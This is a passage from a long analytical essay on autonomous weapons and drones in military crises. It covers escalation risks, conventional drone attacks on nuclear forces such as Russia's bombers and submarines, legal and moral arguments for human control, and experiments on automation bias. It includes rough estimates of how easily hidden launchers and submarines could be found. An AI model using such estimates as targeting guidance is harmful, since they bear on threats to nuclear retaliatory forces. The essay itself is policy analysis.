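Autonomous systems could also make a crisis less dangerous, because they can keep watch for longer than a crew and give leaders better information. Lin-Greenberg reviews work by scholars who describe "deterrence by detection", in which drones reveal an enemy's preparations early, so the other side can get ready and the enemy has less hope of surprise. Drones could also show that a feared mobilisation isn't happening. Surveillance works best when both sides accept being watched, because using a drone to follow a rival's nuclear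 forces may look like preparation for an attack.

Uncrewed forces can also make it easier to hold fire. A captain under fire has a crew to protect and may have only seconds to decide, but a navy can program an uncrewed boat to risk being hit rather than shoot back. If the Borian boats had moved away and sent video at 14:00:05 instead of firing, Boria's president would have learned at 14:20 that he had lost one boat and no sailors. He could have waited a week for an explanation.

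Other states might exploit that patience. If Boria never defended its boats, Arland could sink them one at a time until Boria had to give up the reef or fight for it. Payne's games give some support to this worry. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. Boria could reduce the problem by letting its boats withdraw and having people decide later whether to retaliate.

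Lin-Greenberg's wargames are still the best evidence that drones can calm a crisis. In War on the Rocks he concludes that replacing crewed aircraft with drones can lower escalation and make crises more stable. But the drone in his games was a remotely piloted Predator, and people decided how to respond to its loss. The benefit came from having no crew aboard, which does not require letting software choose targets. Autonomy would be useful if it let a boat navigate, keep watch and withdraw when jamming cut its link. A navy that limited autonomy to these tasks would have to accept losing some boats that could otherwise have fired back.

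## Conventional drones that threaten nuclear forces

A drone with ordinary explosives can threaten a state's ability to retaliate in a nuclear war by finding or damaging its missile launchers, bombers or submarines, the radars that warn of an attack, or the links that carry a launch order. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025 to damage Russian early-warning radars, warning aircraft and strategic bombers.

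A state that loses a launcher has one fewer weapon for retaliation. Losing a radar leaves its weapons intact but makes its leaders less able to tell whether missiles are coming. If an attack cuts the command links, the weapons may survive but be unusable until someone restores contact.

### The pressure to fire first

Suppose a small nuclear power hides its missiles on trucks in a forest, and a stronger rival's drones appear overhead. The rival may only want to watch, or to destroy conventional missiles based nearby. The small power's leaders can't tell, and each launcher they lose weakens their ability to retaliate, so they have a reason to fire while they still can. The rival can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack the launchers sooner. Klare's cyberattack example follows the same logic.

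Firing first would still be a terrible choice in most crises. Suppose the leaders put the cost of a nuclear war that they start at 100, and the cost of suffering a nuclear attack after losing their weapons at 120. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. Firing first is the better choice only if

chance of attack × 120 > 100

which means they must think an attack more than 83 percent likely. Drones over a forest would rarely justify that much certainty.

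Leaders who fear that drones could destroy their nuclear weapons are more likely to scatter their launchers, let local commanders fire without further orders, or adopt launch on warning. Each step protects the weapons but makes an accident more likely, and a rival may mistake it for preparation to attack. Chinese and Russian experts already worry that better tracking of mobile launchers could threaten their countries' ability to retaliate, according to Su and colleagues. The United States has cited China's new missile silos as evidence that China may be moving towards launch on warning.

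### Eight hidden launchers

How good would a search have to be to disarm a state? Suppose the state has eight hidden launchers, the attacker destroys every one he finds, and finding one doesn't help him find another. If he finds each with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − p^8

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
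|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |

Even an attacker who finds each launcher with 90 percent probability will probably face retaliation, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Few leaders would take that risk. But the defender would still have a 43 percent chance of losing every launcher in such an attack, which can be frightening even if the odds deter the attacker. Large arsenals are much safer, because the same search would miss ten out of 100 launchers on average.

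The calculation assumes that each launcher's luck is independent. Real launchers share garrisons, roads, camouflage and radio procedures, so an attacker who learns to recognise one may recognise them all. Suppose he makes such a breakthrough half the time and then finds each launcher with 90 percent probability, but otherwise manages only 10 percent. The average is still 50 percent, yet the chance that at least one launcher survives is much lower:

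0.5 × (1 − 0.9^8) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1^8) ≈ 0.78

The chance of losing all eight rises from 1 in 256 to more than 1 in 5. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of nuclear forces, since a breakthrough against trucks does little against submarines.

The calculation also assumes that every launcher found is destroyed. A truck moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 80 kilometres two hours after it is found, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. The target may also be a decoy. If the attacker finds 90 percent of the launchers but destroys only 70 percent of those, each launcher has a 63 percent chance of being destroyed, and the chance that at least one survives rises from 57 to 97.5 percent.

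In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Armed drones that stay overhead could do better because they would not have to wait for a strike from elsewhere. But they would have to survive over defended territory, and there is no public evidence that anyone has hunted mobile nuclear missiles this way.

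### The attack of June 2025

Parked bombers are much easier to find. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia. They struck four air bases, two of them more than 1,600 kilometres from Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. The attack took over 18 months to plan. A truck bound for a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Russian far east, reportedly caught fire on the way.

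Estimates of the damage vary widely:

| Source | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 hit, at least 13 of them destroyed |
| Janes, a defence intelligence company | At least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged |
| CSIS, from early images and videos | At least 14 destroyed or damaged, including 11 bombers |
| Russian defence ministry | Several caught fire at two bases |

The Janes figure comes from *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, an analysis by the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann in the newsletter Missile Matters. The figures differ partly because CSIS wrote within days, before all the satellite images were available, and partly because of how a hit is defined, since a plane with a few holes in it counts as hit.

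President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack had damaged or destroyed 34 percent of Russia's bombers that carry cruise missiles. The share of Russia's strategic nuclear bombers was probably smaller. CSIS puts their number at about 65, and its early count of 11 aircraft hit includes eight of them, or about 12 percent. The other three were Tu-22M3s, which can carry nuclear weapons but are not part of the strategic force.

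Hoffmann estimates that bombers make up only about 10 percent of Russia's strategic delivery vehicles, so Russia would have kept about 90 percent even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber. Bombers are slow to launch and easy to hit on the ground, and Russia relies on submarines and mobile missiles for retaliation. The bomber losses matter more to the conventional war, because Russia uses these aircraft to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and most of the bomber models are out of production.

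Ukraine may have chosen its targets with care. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025), the arms control expert Pavel Podvig says Ukraine seems to have attacked only bombers that take part in raids on it, and to have spared the newer Tu-160s. But Hoffmann lists Tu-160s among the targets, and the burnt truck suggests that luck also limited the attack. New START allowed hangars, so Podvig rejects the popular claim that the treaty had forced Russia to park its bombers in the open.

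Accounts also differ on who aimed the drones. CSIS says the drones located and struck their targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Podvig says operators reportedly selected the targets, which agrees with Ukraine's statement that each drone had a pilot. Both accounts could be right if the software took over only when the video link failed.

Ukraine has kept attacking the bombers, now with long-range drones. It hit one Tu-95 at the Engels base on 17 July 2026 and another in late August, according to the Ukrainian security service in *Tu-95MS and warehouses hit at "Engels" airfield in Russia*. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames* reports that satellite images confirm both are out of action. In September Russia moved more Tu-95s to Ukrainka, where an open-source tracker cited in Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina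 distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* counted 50 strategic bombers on 11 September. Ukrainka's distance from Ukraine gives them some protection, but with most of the fleet at one airfield, a single successful attack could do far more damage.

### Russia's restraint

Moscow called the June attack state terrorism, and some experts feared it would lead to nuclear use, according to Global Voices' *How the impact of ‘Operation Spiderweb’ is reshaping Russia's war on Ukraine* (2025). President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. Within a week, Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities. Its defence ministry described the attack as retaliation, though Russia had already been carrying out similar raids. CSIS found no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

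According to CSIS, Russia has reacted more sharply to Ukrainian strikes when it thought Western governments had helped. Its reaction was mild when Ukraine destroyed Tu-22M3s with its own drones in 2023. After Ukraine struck early-warning radars in May 2024, a Russian deputy foreign minister warned the United States that the response could be "asymmetrical". When Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia that November, Russia struck Ukraine with an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads.

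Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation after conventional attacks on nuclear forces. The June attack refutes the idea that escalation is automatic. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* adds that Russia's nuclear warnings had failed to stop Ukraine from attacking. But Massa makes an exception for the most dangerous attacks, those that threaten to destroy a large part of a state's arsenal. He thinks the state might then use nuclear weapons to force the attacks to stop.

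Russia could be patient in June 2025 because it still had its missiles and submarines, and Ukraine could not follow up with a nuclear strike. If the United States had launched the same drones, Russian leaders might have seen the attack as the start of a nuclear first strike. Hoffmann thinks that destroying a missile submarine in dock would also cross a much more serious threshold.

The record is also short. The attacks on bombers in July and August 2023, the radar strikes, Spiderweb and the two attacks in 2026 make six episodes, all without nuclear use. Even if each had carried a 10 percent chance of a nuclear response, the chance of no nuclear response in any of the six would have been 0.9^6, or about 53 percent, so the record can't rule out a risk that large.

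Massa also suggests that the United States could use drones to help threaten China's growing nuclear arsenal, and so need fewer extra warheads of its own. That might save money, but it would give China another reason to launch on warning. Russia may respond to its losses by rebuilding its forces differently, and Starchak (2025) warns that Russia's plans will be harder to predict while arms control is not functioning.

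### The drone clause in Russian doctrine

Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, just over six months before Spiderweb. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is reliable data on a "massive launch" of air and space weapons that cross Russia's border. These include aircraft, cruise missiles and "unmanned" vehicles, or drones.

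The clause does not require the drones to carry nuclear warheads or to hit anything, and it does not define "massive". It also does not oblige Russia to respond, because the president decides whether to do so. In comments published by the Russian International Affairs Council, Oleg Krivolapov of the Russian Academy of Sciences says the leadership will judge each case by its circumstances. Dmitri Trenin, a scholar at HSE University in Moscow, takes the clause to mean that a massed drone attack is sufficient grounds for a nuclear strike, regardless of the drones' capabilities.

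Russia has not acted on Trenin's reading. In March 2025 it said it had shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons. The clause as worded did not cover Spiderweb, because those drones took off inside Russia instead of flying across the border.

A neighbouring clause comes closer to applying, as it covers actions against critical military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. CSIS thinks Spiderweb met this condition. Podvig disagrees because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. His argument about bombers is stronger, but the clause applies more clearly to early-warning radars, and Ukraine had already struck such radars.

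Scholars disagree about how much the drone clause changed. The Belfer Center at Harvard calls it an entirely new condition, while Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs, argues that earlier conditions probably covered such weapons without naming them. *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use* (Grajewski, 2024) connects the clause to Putin's long-standing fear of a strike that kills Russia's leaders. Grajewski considers the doctrine mainly a way to manipulate adversaries' fears, and she doubts that Putin would study its clauses before a nuclear decision. Another clause treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which lets Moscow threaten Ukraine's Western suppliers too.

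Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, went further in November 2026, writing that a massive non-nuclear air attack could justify a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it might cause a technological, environmental or social disaster. The doctrine lists attacks on environmentally hazardous sites as a military risk, but not among the conditions for nuclear use. Fakti.bg's *Dmitry Medvedev Allows for a Preventive Nuclear Strike* notes that Medvedev's article does not change the doctrine. He also said that Moscow first assesses whether a nuclear response would be proportionate, according to a TASS post that the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reproduced. Medvedev has made many nuclear threats since 2022, so this one is weak evidence of what Russia would do.

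### What an incoming drone carries

Radar can show a drone's position, speed and approximate size, but not its payload. The drones in Spiderweb were too small to carry a nuclear warhead, though similar ones have dropped tear gas. A defender may have to guess what a much larger drone is carrying.

In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear. He may have had political reasons to dramatise the danger, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. A propeller drone is much slower, and at 185 km/h would take more than an hour and a half to cover 300 kilometres. The defender would have time to telephone the other government or shoot the drone down,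 but would know no more about its payload.

Ukraine faces this uncertainty. The Russian bombers and crews that fire conventional Kh-101 missiles at it also train to fire the nuclear version, the Kh-102. Ukraine treats each raid as conventional because all the previous ones were. This is reasonable, but the pattern of past raids would give no warning of the first nuclear one.

Waiting until a drone hits would reveal what it was carrying. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can take that risk, but a state with eight launchers might not be able to. The drone clause in Russia's nuclear doctrine permits a nuclear response before anyone knows the payload, and a mistaken report of a chemical attack could lead Russia to invoke the doctrine's separate clause on weapons of mass destruction.

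Governments can reduce the risk by warning each other before a launch. Russia notified the United States shortly before it fired the Oreshnik missile in November 2024. Governments could not give notice of every drone in a war that uses thousands, so a standing pledge to keep nuclear warheads off certain types would be more practical. But an adversary would struggle to verify that pledge without inspecting the drones.

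### Whether sea drones can find submarines

Missile submarines are the most secure part of most large arsenals, so a reliable way to find them would do more damage to second-strike capability than any attack on bombers. Su and colleagues cite a May 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argues that AI, better sensors and autonomous systems threaten US missile submarines and proposes truck-mounted missiles as a backup. Those missiles would depend on the kind of concealment that Chinese and Russian experts fear is becoming less reliable.

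In 1978 the American submarine Batfish followed a Soviet missile submarine for 44 days. Soviet submarines of that period were noisy, and the United States used expensive crewed vessels to trail them. Some hope, and others fear, that large numbers of cheap sea drones could trail quieter submarines.

Missile submarines are hard to find underwater. Light and radar penetrate only a short way into seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern missile submarines make very little noise. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either having detected the other. Neither was searching for submarines, and sensors have since improved, but the accident shows that a quiet submarine can come very close without being heard.

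The search area is also enormous. If a drone could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, which may be optimistic, it would cover about 79 square kilometres. Covering a million square kilometres, roughly 1 percent of the Atlantic, would take about 12,700 drones. If each gave one false alarm a week, the navy would have about 1,800 to check every day.

Following a submarine is harder than hearing it once. Underwater gliders can stay at sea for months but move at about one knot, so even a slow submarine leaves them behind. Faster drones soon run out of energy, because the power they need rises roughly with the cube of their speed. One that lasted eight days at three knots would last about a day at six. A drone must also report what it hears, and it would have as much trouble communicating from under water as Poseidon would. An attacker would have to solve these problems for every submarine at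 sea at the same time.

Supporters of the idea can reply that drones don't need to search the whole ocean, because submarines leave from known ports and some must pass through straits or gaps. With the same 5-kilometre range, about 100 drones could form a line 1,000 kilometres long. A small fleet is also more exposed. Britain has four missile submarines and may have only one on patrol. If drones had a 50 percent chance of finding it, its chance of survival would be 50 percent, compared with a 99.6 percent chance that at least one of eight launchers survives.

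Recent developments support the narrower claim about ports and gaps. Britain is planning a network of drones, ships and aircraft, called Atlantic Bastion, to detect Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. The German company Helsing says its underwater glider can listen for up to three months. Neither the plan nor the sales claim shows that drones can keep track of a quiet submarine. In December 2025 Ukraine said its underwater drones had disabled a Russian submarine in port at Novorossiysk, which Russia denied. That submarine was diesel-electric, carried no ballistic missiles and was moored at a known location.

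No sea drone is publicly known to have tracked a nuclear missile submarine through a patrol. A navy would keep such a success secret, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence, but the physical limits apply to secret programmes too. Submarines in the open ocean are probably still safe from drones. The risk is greater in port and as they leave it, and it is most serious for countries that depend on a single submarine at sea.

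## The case for human control and the objections to it

Many governments, lawyers and campaigners respond to these dangers by demanding that people keep control of decisions to use force. They base their case on the law of war, the morality of killing, accountability and the value of delay. These arguments don't apply equally to every weapon, and a person's approval provides little control if that person accepts whatever a machine recommends.

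### What control requires

A person controls an attack only if several conditions hold at once.

| Part of control | What the person needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowledge of what the weapon's sensors detect and when they fail | Training covers only which button to press |
| Information | Current evidence about the target and the people near it | The screen shows only a label and a score |
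| Time | Long enough to check the evidence or ask for more | The next request arrives within seconds |
| Limits on area and duration | Boundaries within which the person's judgment stays valid | The weapon searches a whole district all day |
| Power to abort | A working way to stop the attack | Jamming cuts the link |
| Responsibility | The knowledge that he or she will answer for the result | Ten people each handle one step and nobody owns the decision |

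Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, show how people can approve attacks without having real control over them. Lavender searches surveillance data for likely members of armed groups. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mostly checking that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. On this account, a person approved every attack but had neither the time nor the information to catch the errors.

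The Israeli military disputes the account. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) also think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. If so, people did make the decision, but they made much of it when they set that level, before anyone looked at a name.

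### Judging an attack in advance

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, is the most prominent advocate of the legal argument. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) relies on three rules for anyone who plans or decides on an attack:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. They must spare civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight.
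- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution.** They must do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm to a minimum and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

All three depend on circumstances that can change quickly. A lorry full of ammunition is a lawful target on an empty road, but attacking it outside a crowded school would probably be disproportionate. A hotel can become a military objective when troops move in and stop being one when they leave.

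Because the user of an autonomous weapon chooses no specific target, the ICRC concludes that before activating it he must make sure that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. He can do that only within tight limits. Suppose that civilian lorries which the software could mistake for army ones enter the search area at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that none enters is

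e^(−hours / 2)

or 92 percent if the weapon searches for ten minutes, but only 5 percent if it searches for six hours. Doubling the area would roughly double the traffic, with the same effect as doubling the time.

A warship or tank will probably still be a lawful target when an autonomous weapon finds it, but a soldier may not be, because he gains protection the moment he surrenders or loses consciousness. States also don't agree on a single way to surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States treats it as a request to negotiate. A sensor may detect little difference between a man laying down his rifle and one about to aim it. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It adds that using them in swarms, without the ability to recognise surrender, could breach the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

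A remote pilot can interpret an unfamiliar gesture. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone.

Supporters of autonomy reply that machines may become more precise than people. The law has never required perfect knowledge, and an artillery crew can't see who walks up to its target after firing. If software made fewer mistakes than soldiers, the duty of precaution might even favour using it.

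This objection is serious, but better recognition would help mainly with distinction. Judging proportionality also requires knowing how much a target matters to the battle, which depends on plans and events that a drone's sensors can't detect. A commander could set a strict rule in advance, such as no attack if anyone is visible within 100 metres. That would work for a radar, whose military value is fairly stable, but less well for a bridge that matters only while enemy troops are about to cross it. The comparison with artillery is also weaker than it looks, because a shell lands within a minute or two at a place its crew chose, so the facts have much less time to change than during a search lasting hours.

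The legal argument supports limits on targets, area and time more than a ban on all autonomous weapons, and the ICRC does not ask for a complete ban. A commander who chooses a weapon too fast to interrupt cannot then plead that he had no time to stop it. The ICRC thinks the duty of precaution may have required him to use a weapon that left time to intervene, if that was feasible. The UN expert group agreed in 2023 that compliance with these rules requires control, as the ICRC noted in a submission to the UN secretary-general. States still disagree about how much control the existing rules require.

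### Leaving the killing to a machine

Even a lawful attack might be wrong if nobody decided to kill the person who died. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022), which includes the ICRC, objects that autonomous weapons would replace human decisions about life and death with "sensors, software and machine processes". Klare describes a widely shared moral and religious principle that only a human may take another human's life. L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre on civilian victims of war, summarises the ICRC's ethical concerns as loss of human agency, loss of dignity and erosion of moral responsibility.

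The argument from dignity is that a soldier can recognise his target as a person and decide not to shoot, while software only compares sensor data with a profile. Some military personnel seem to share this intuition. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral judgment even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The intuition was common among the participants, but that does not show it is correct.

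People also commit atrocities in war. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and a machine would not have killed them out of anger, fear or revenge. Artillery crews have also killed people they never saw, so it isn't clear that a human decision always gives the victim much dignity.

Advocates of human control can reply that people sometimes refuse to go along with atrocities. At My Lai, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and arranged the villagers' rescue. Software does not act out of anger, but it would carry out a criminal order as reliably as a lawful one. Most of the soldiers at My Lai did nothing to stop the killing, however, so human conscience is an unreliable safeguard.

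The moral argument would be weaker if autonomous weapons proved much safer for civilians. Suppose they killed 50 civilians in a campaign in which soldiers would have killed 100. Insisting on human decisions would then lead to 50 more deaths, and few of the victims would think the dignity of a human decision worth dying for. No public evidence shows that autonomous weapons come close to this. Until such evidence appears, the moral argument is a good reason to keep machines from choosing human targets, but it is a weak objection to weapons that shoot down missiles.

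### Who answers for a wrongful attack

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. He reasoned that its programmers did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warns that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for violations of the law.

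Responsibility also affects what people do before an attack, since a soldier who expects to answer for it has more reason to check the target. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly because they can share the blame with it.

The obvious objection is that someone activates the weapon. If that person could foresee what it would do, they are responsible in the ordinary way. If they could not, they were reckless to launch it, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. This answer covers many cases, but it is harder to apply when a weapon passes every reasonable test, a commander uses it as instructed, and an unforeseen fault makes it attack a column of refugees. The commander may have done nothing criminal, and the programmers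 may have been careful too.

Attacks ordered by humans often go unpunished as well. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel, but none faced criminal charges. If an autonomous weapon recorded what its sensors detected and which rule led to the attack, those records might be better evidence than a crew's memory.

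Governments can also accept responsibility without convicting anyone. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require a named commander, reliable records and compensation, but a weaker reason to forbid a weapon. Those measures would do more for victims if they covered crewed aircraft too.

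### Delay, restraint and the pressure for speed

Slower decisions give people a chance to discover mistakes, as officers did during the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that AI may produce recommendations faster than people can question them, which would turn human judgment into a formality.

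Delay can be useful even when nobody has made a mistake. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies leave many of these targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they can't find and attack them all. He and Yuval Shany argue that AI weakens this restraint by finding far more targets. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who identify 100 targets a year and an AI system that identifies 50 a day.

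So large an increase could outweigh a gain in precision. Suppose the analysts are wrong about 5 percent of their targets and the AI about only 1 percent. If the army attacked every target, the analysts would cause five wrongful attacks a year and the AI about 180:

50 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 180

About 18,000 lawful attacks would also take place, and many of them might kill civilians. Shereshevsky presents this danger as theory, not an experimental finding. He leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without AI.

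But delay can be fatal in a massed attack. A supersonic missile flying at 850 metres a second will reach a ship about 35 seconds after the ship detects it 30 kilometres away. If 20 arrive together and an officer needs five seconds to approve each interception, the last approval comes after 100 seconds, and training could not close that gap. The crew can instead decide beforehand to switch on the defences for a limited area and time, and keep the power to stop them, which gives people control over the defence as a whole but not over every shot.

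Jamming is another reason to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that greater autonomy, with appropriate safeguards, can make drones less vulnerable to it. But an army that is willing to miss some legitimate targets can automate a drone's flight without letting the drone choose its own target.

Rivals may not restrain themselves, and a government that does could lose to them. How much this matters depends on the weapon. A country whose submarines can survive an attack loses little by requiring a human order for nuclear launch, so it should require one whatever its rivals do. It could lose much more by giving up swarms that hunt infantry, and may give them up only if its enemies do too. But not every enemy practice is worth copying. If an enemy's drones kill surrendering soldiers, an army doesn't protect its own troops by building drones that do the same.

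### Experiments on automation bias

All four arguments assume that a person adds something to the machine's judgment. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the main danger of military AI is people's excessive reliance on it rather than autonomy itself. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

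*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence of excessive trust in AI. Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in images that left them uncertain, and then heard a robot's assessment. The robot sometimes disagreed at random, and participants reversed their identifications after it did.

Experiments with military personnel are more reassuring. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when they received more detail about the evidence. The researchers found no sign of automation bias. *AI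 for Military Support* (Schneier 2026) reproduces the study's abstract.

This result weakens the common assumption that officers will approve anything a computer suggests. But the comparison is between trust in an AI and trust in human analysts, and officers could trust both too much. More detail made the participants more willing to act on the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is right. A commenter on Schneier's post says the paper also found that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is accurate, it supports the objection that human judgment has its own faults.

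Kahn and colleagues measured whether people followed advice that was wrong. In May 2025 they showed ten pictures of aircraft to each of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The researchers compared the cadets with 702 of those adults, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

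The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves:

| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

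The second row is the most useful because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did, though still about once in every 12 times they received it. In practice rounds, cadets also identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they can't show that military training caused it.

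The figures in the last row probably exaggerate distrust of the AI. The study counts advice as rejected if the participant did not switch answers. Its 516 cadet rounds are also about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

Many of those "rejections" may therefore come from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

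Cadets paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was said to be than to whether it was human. They changed their answers after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 percent from one described as still in testing. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but a contractor's exaggerated claims might mislead them. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

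In an Australian experiment, Dobos and colleagues had 81 trainee officers watch 12 short films each, as if through the sight of a remote weapon, and decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some films carried labels like those of AI object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on their decisions. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and 81 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

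The same experiment raises worries about unaided human judgment. In one series of films, the trainees did far worse when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the sharper footage the trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when he held a camera, so they would have shot most of the people holding cameras. They did much better in a second series, which used a gun and a phone.

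One plausible explanation for the mixed results is that people defer to a machine when they can't check its answer. The Australian trainees could see the person and judge for themselves, while Holbrook's participants were unsure what they had seen. If this is right, an operator who receives only a name and a score is much more likely to accept a wrong answer than one who watches live video.

None of these experiments reproduces weeks of fatigue and hundreds of approvals, during which the machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make its human supervisor less useful. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations, the operator may have approved hundreds of correct ones before seeing it. Commanders could insert known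 errors to keep operators alert, as airport security services do with images of fake weapons, but this takes time that a rushed targeting cell may not have.

### Nuclear launch, attacks on people and missile defence

The arguments have different force for different weapons.

| Argument for human control | Nuclear launch | Swarms aimed at people | Defence against missiles and drones |
|---|---|---|---|
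| Law | Limited: a human order doesn't make an unlawful strike lawful | Strong: people can surrender or prove to be civilians | Weak over open sea, stronger near airliners |
| Morality | Strong: one decision could kill millions | Strong, unless machines prove much safer | Weak: the targets are usually objects |
| Accountability | Limited: punishment may come too late to matter | Moderate | Moderate |
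| Delay and restraint | Very strong | Strong, but it can cost battles | Weak: delay can kill the defenders |

The case for human control is strongest for nuclear launch, because a mistake could kill millions and nobody could undo it. Real attacks are also so rare that nobody can learn from experience whether an automated system works. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Klare in 2019 that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control gave him pause.

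The experiments on automation bias complicate the case for human control but don't overturn it. A president with six minutes and one screen can't check a warning independently, much like a participant in those experiments guessing at an unclear image. Requiring a human order is therefore not enough unless the president also has independent evidence, advisers who are free to question the warning, and time to listen to them.

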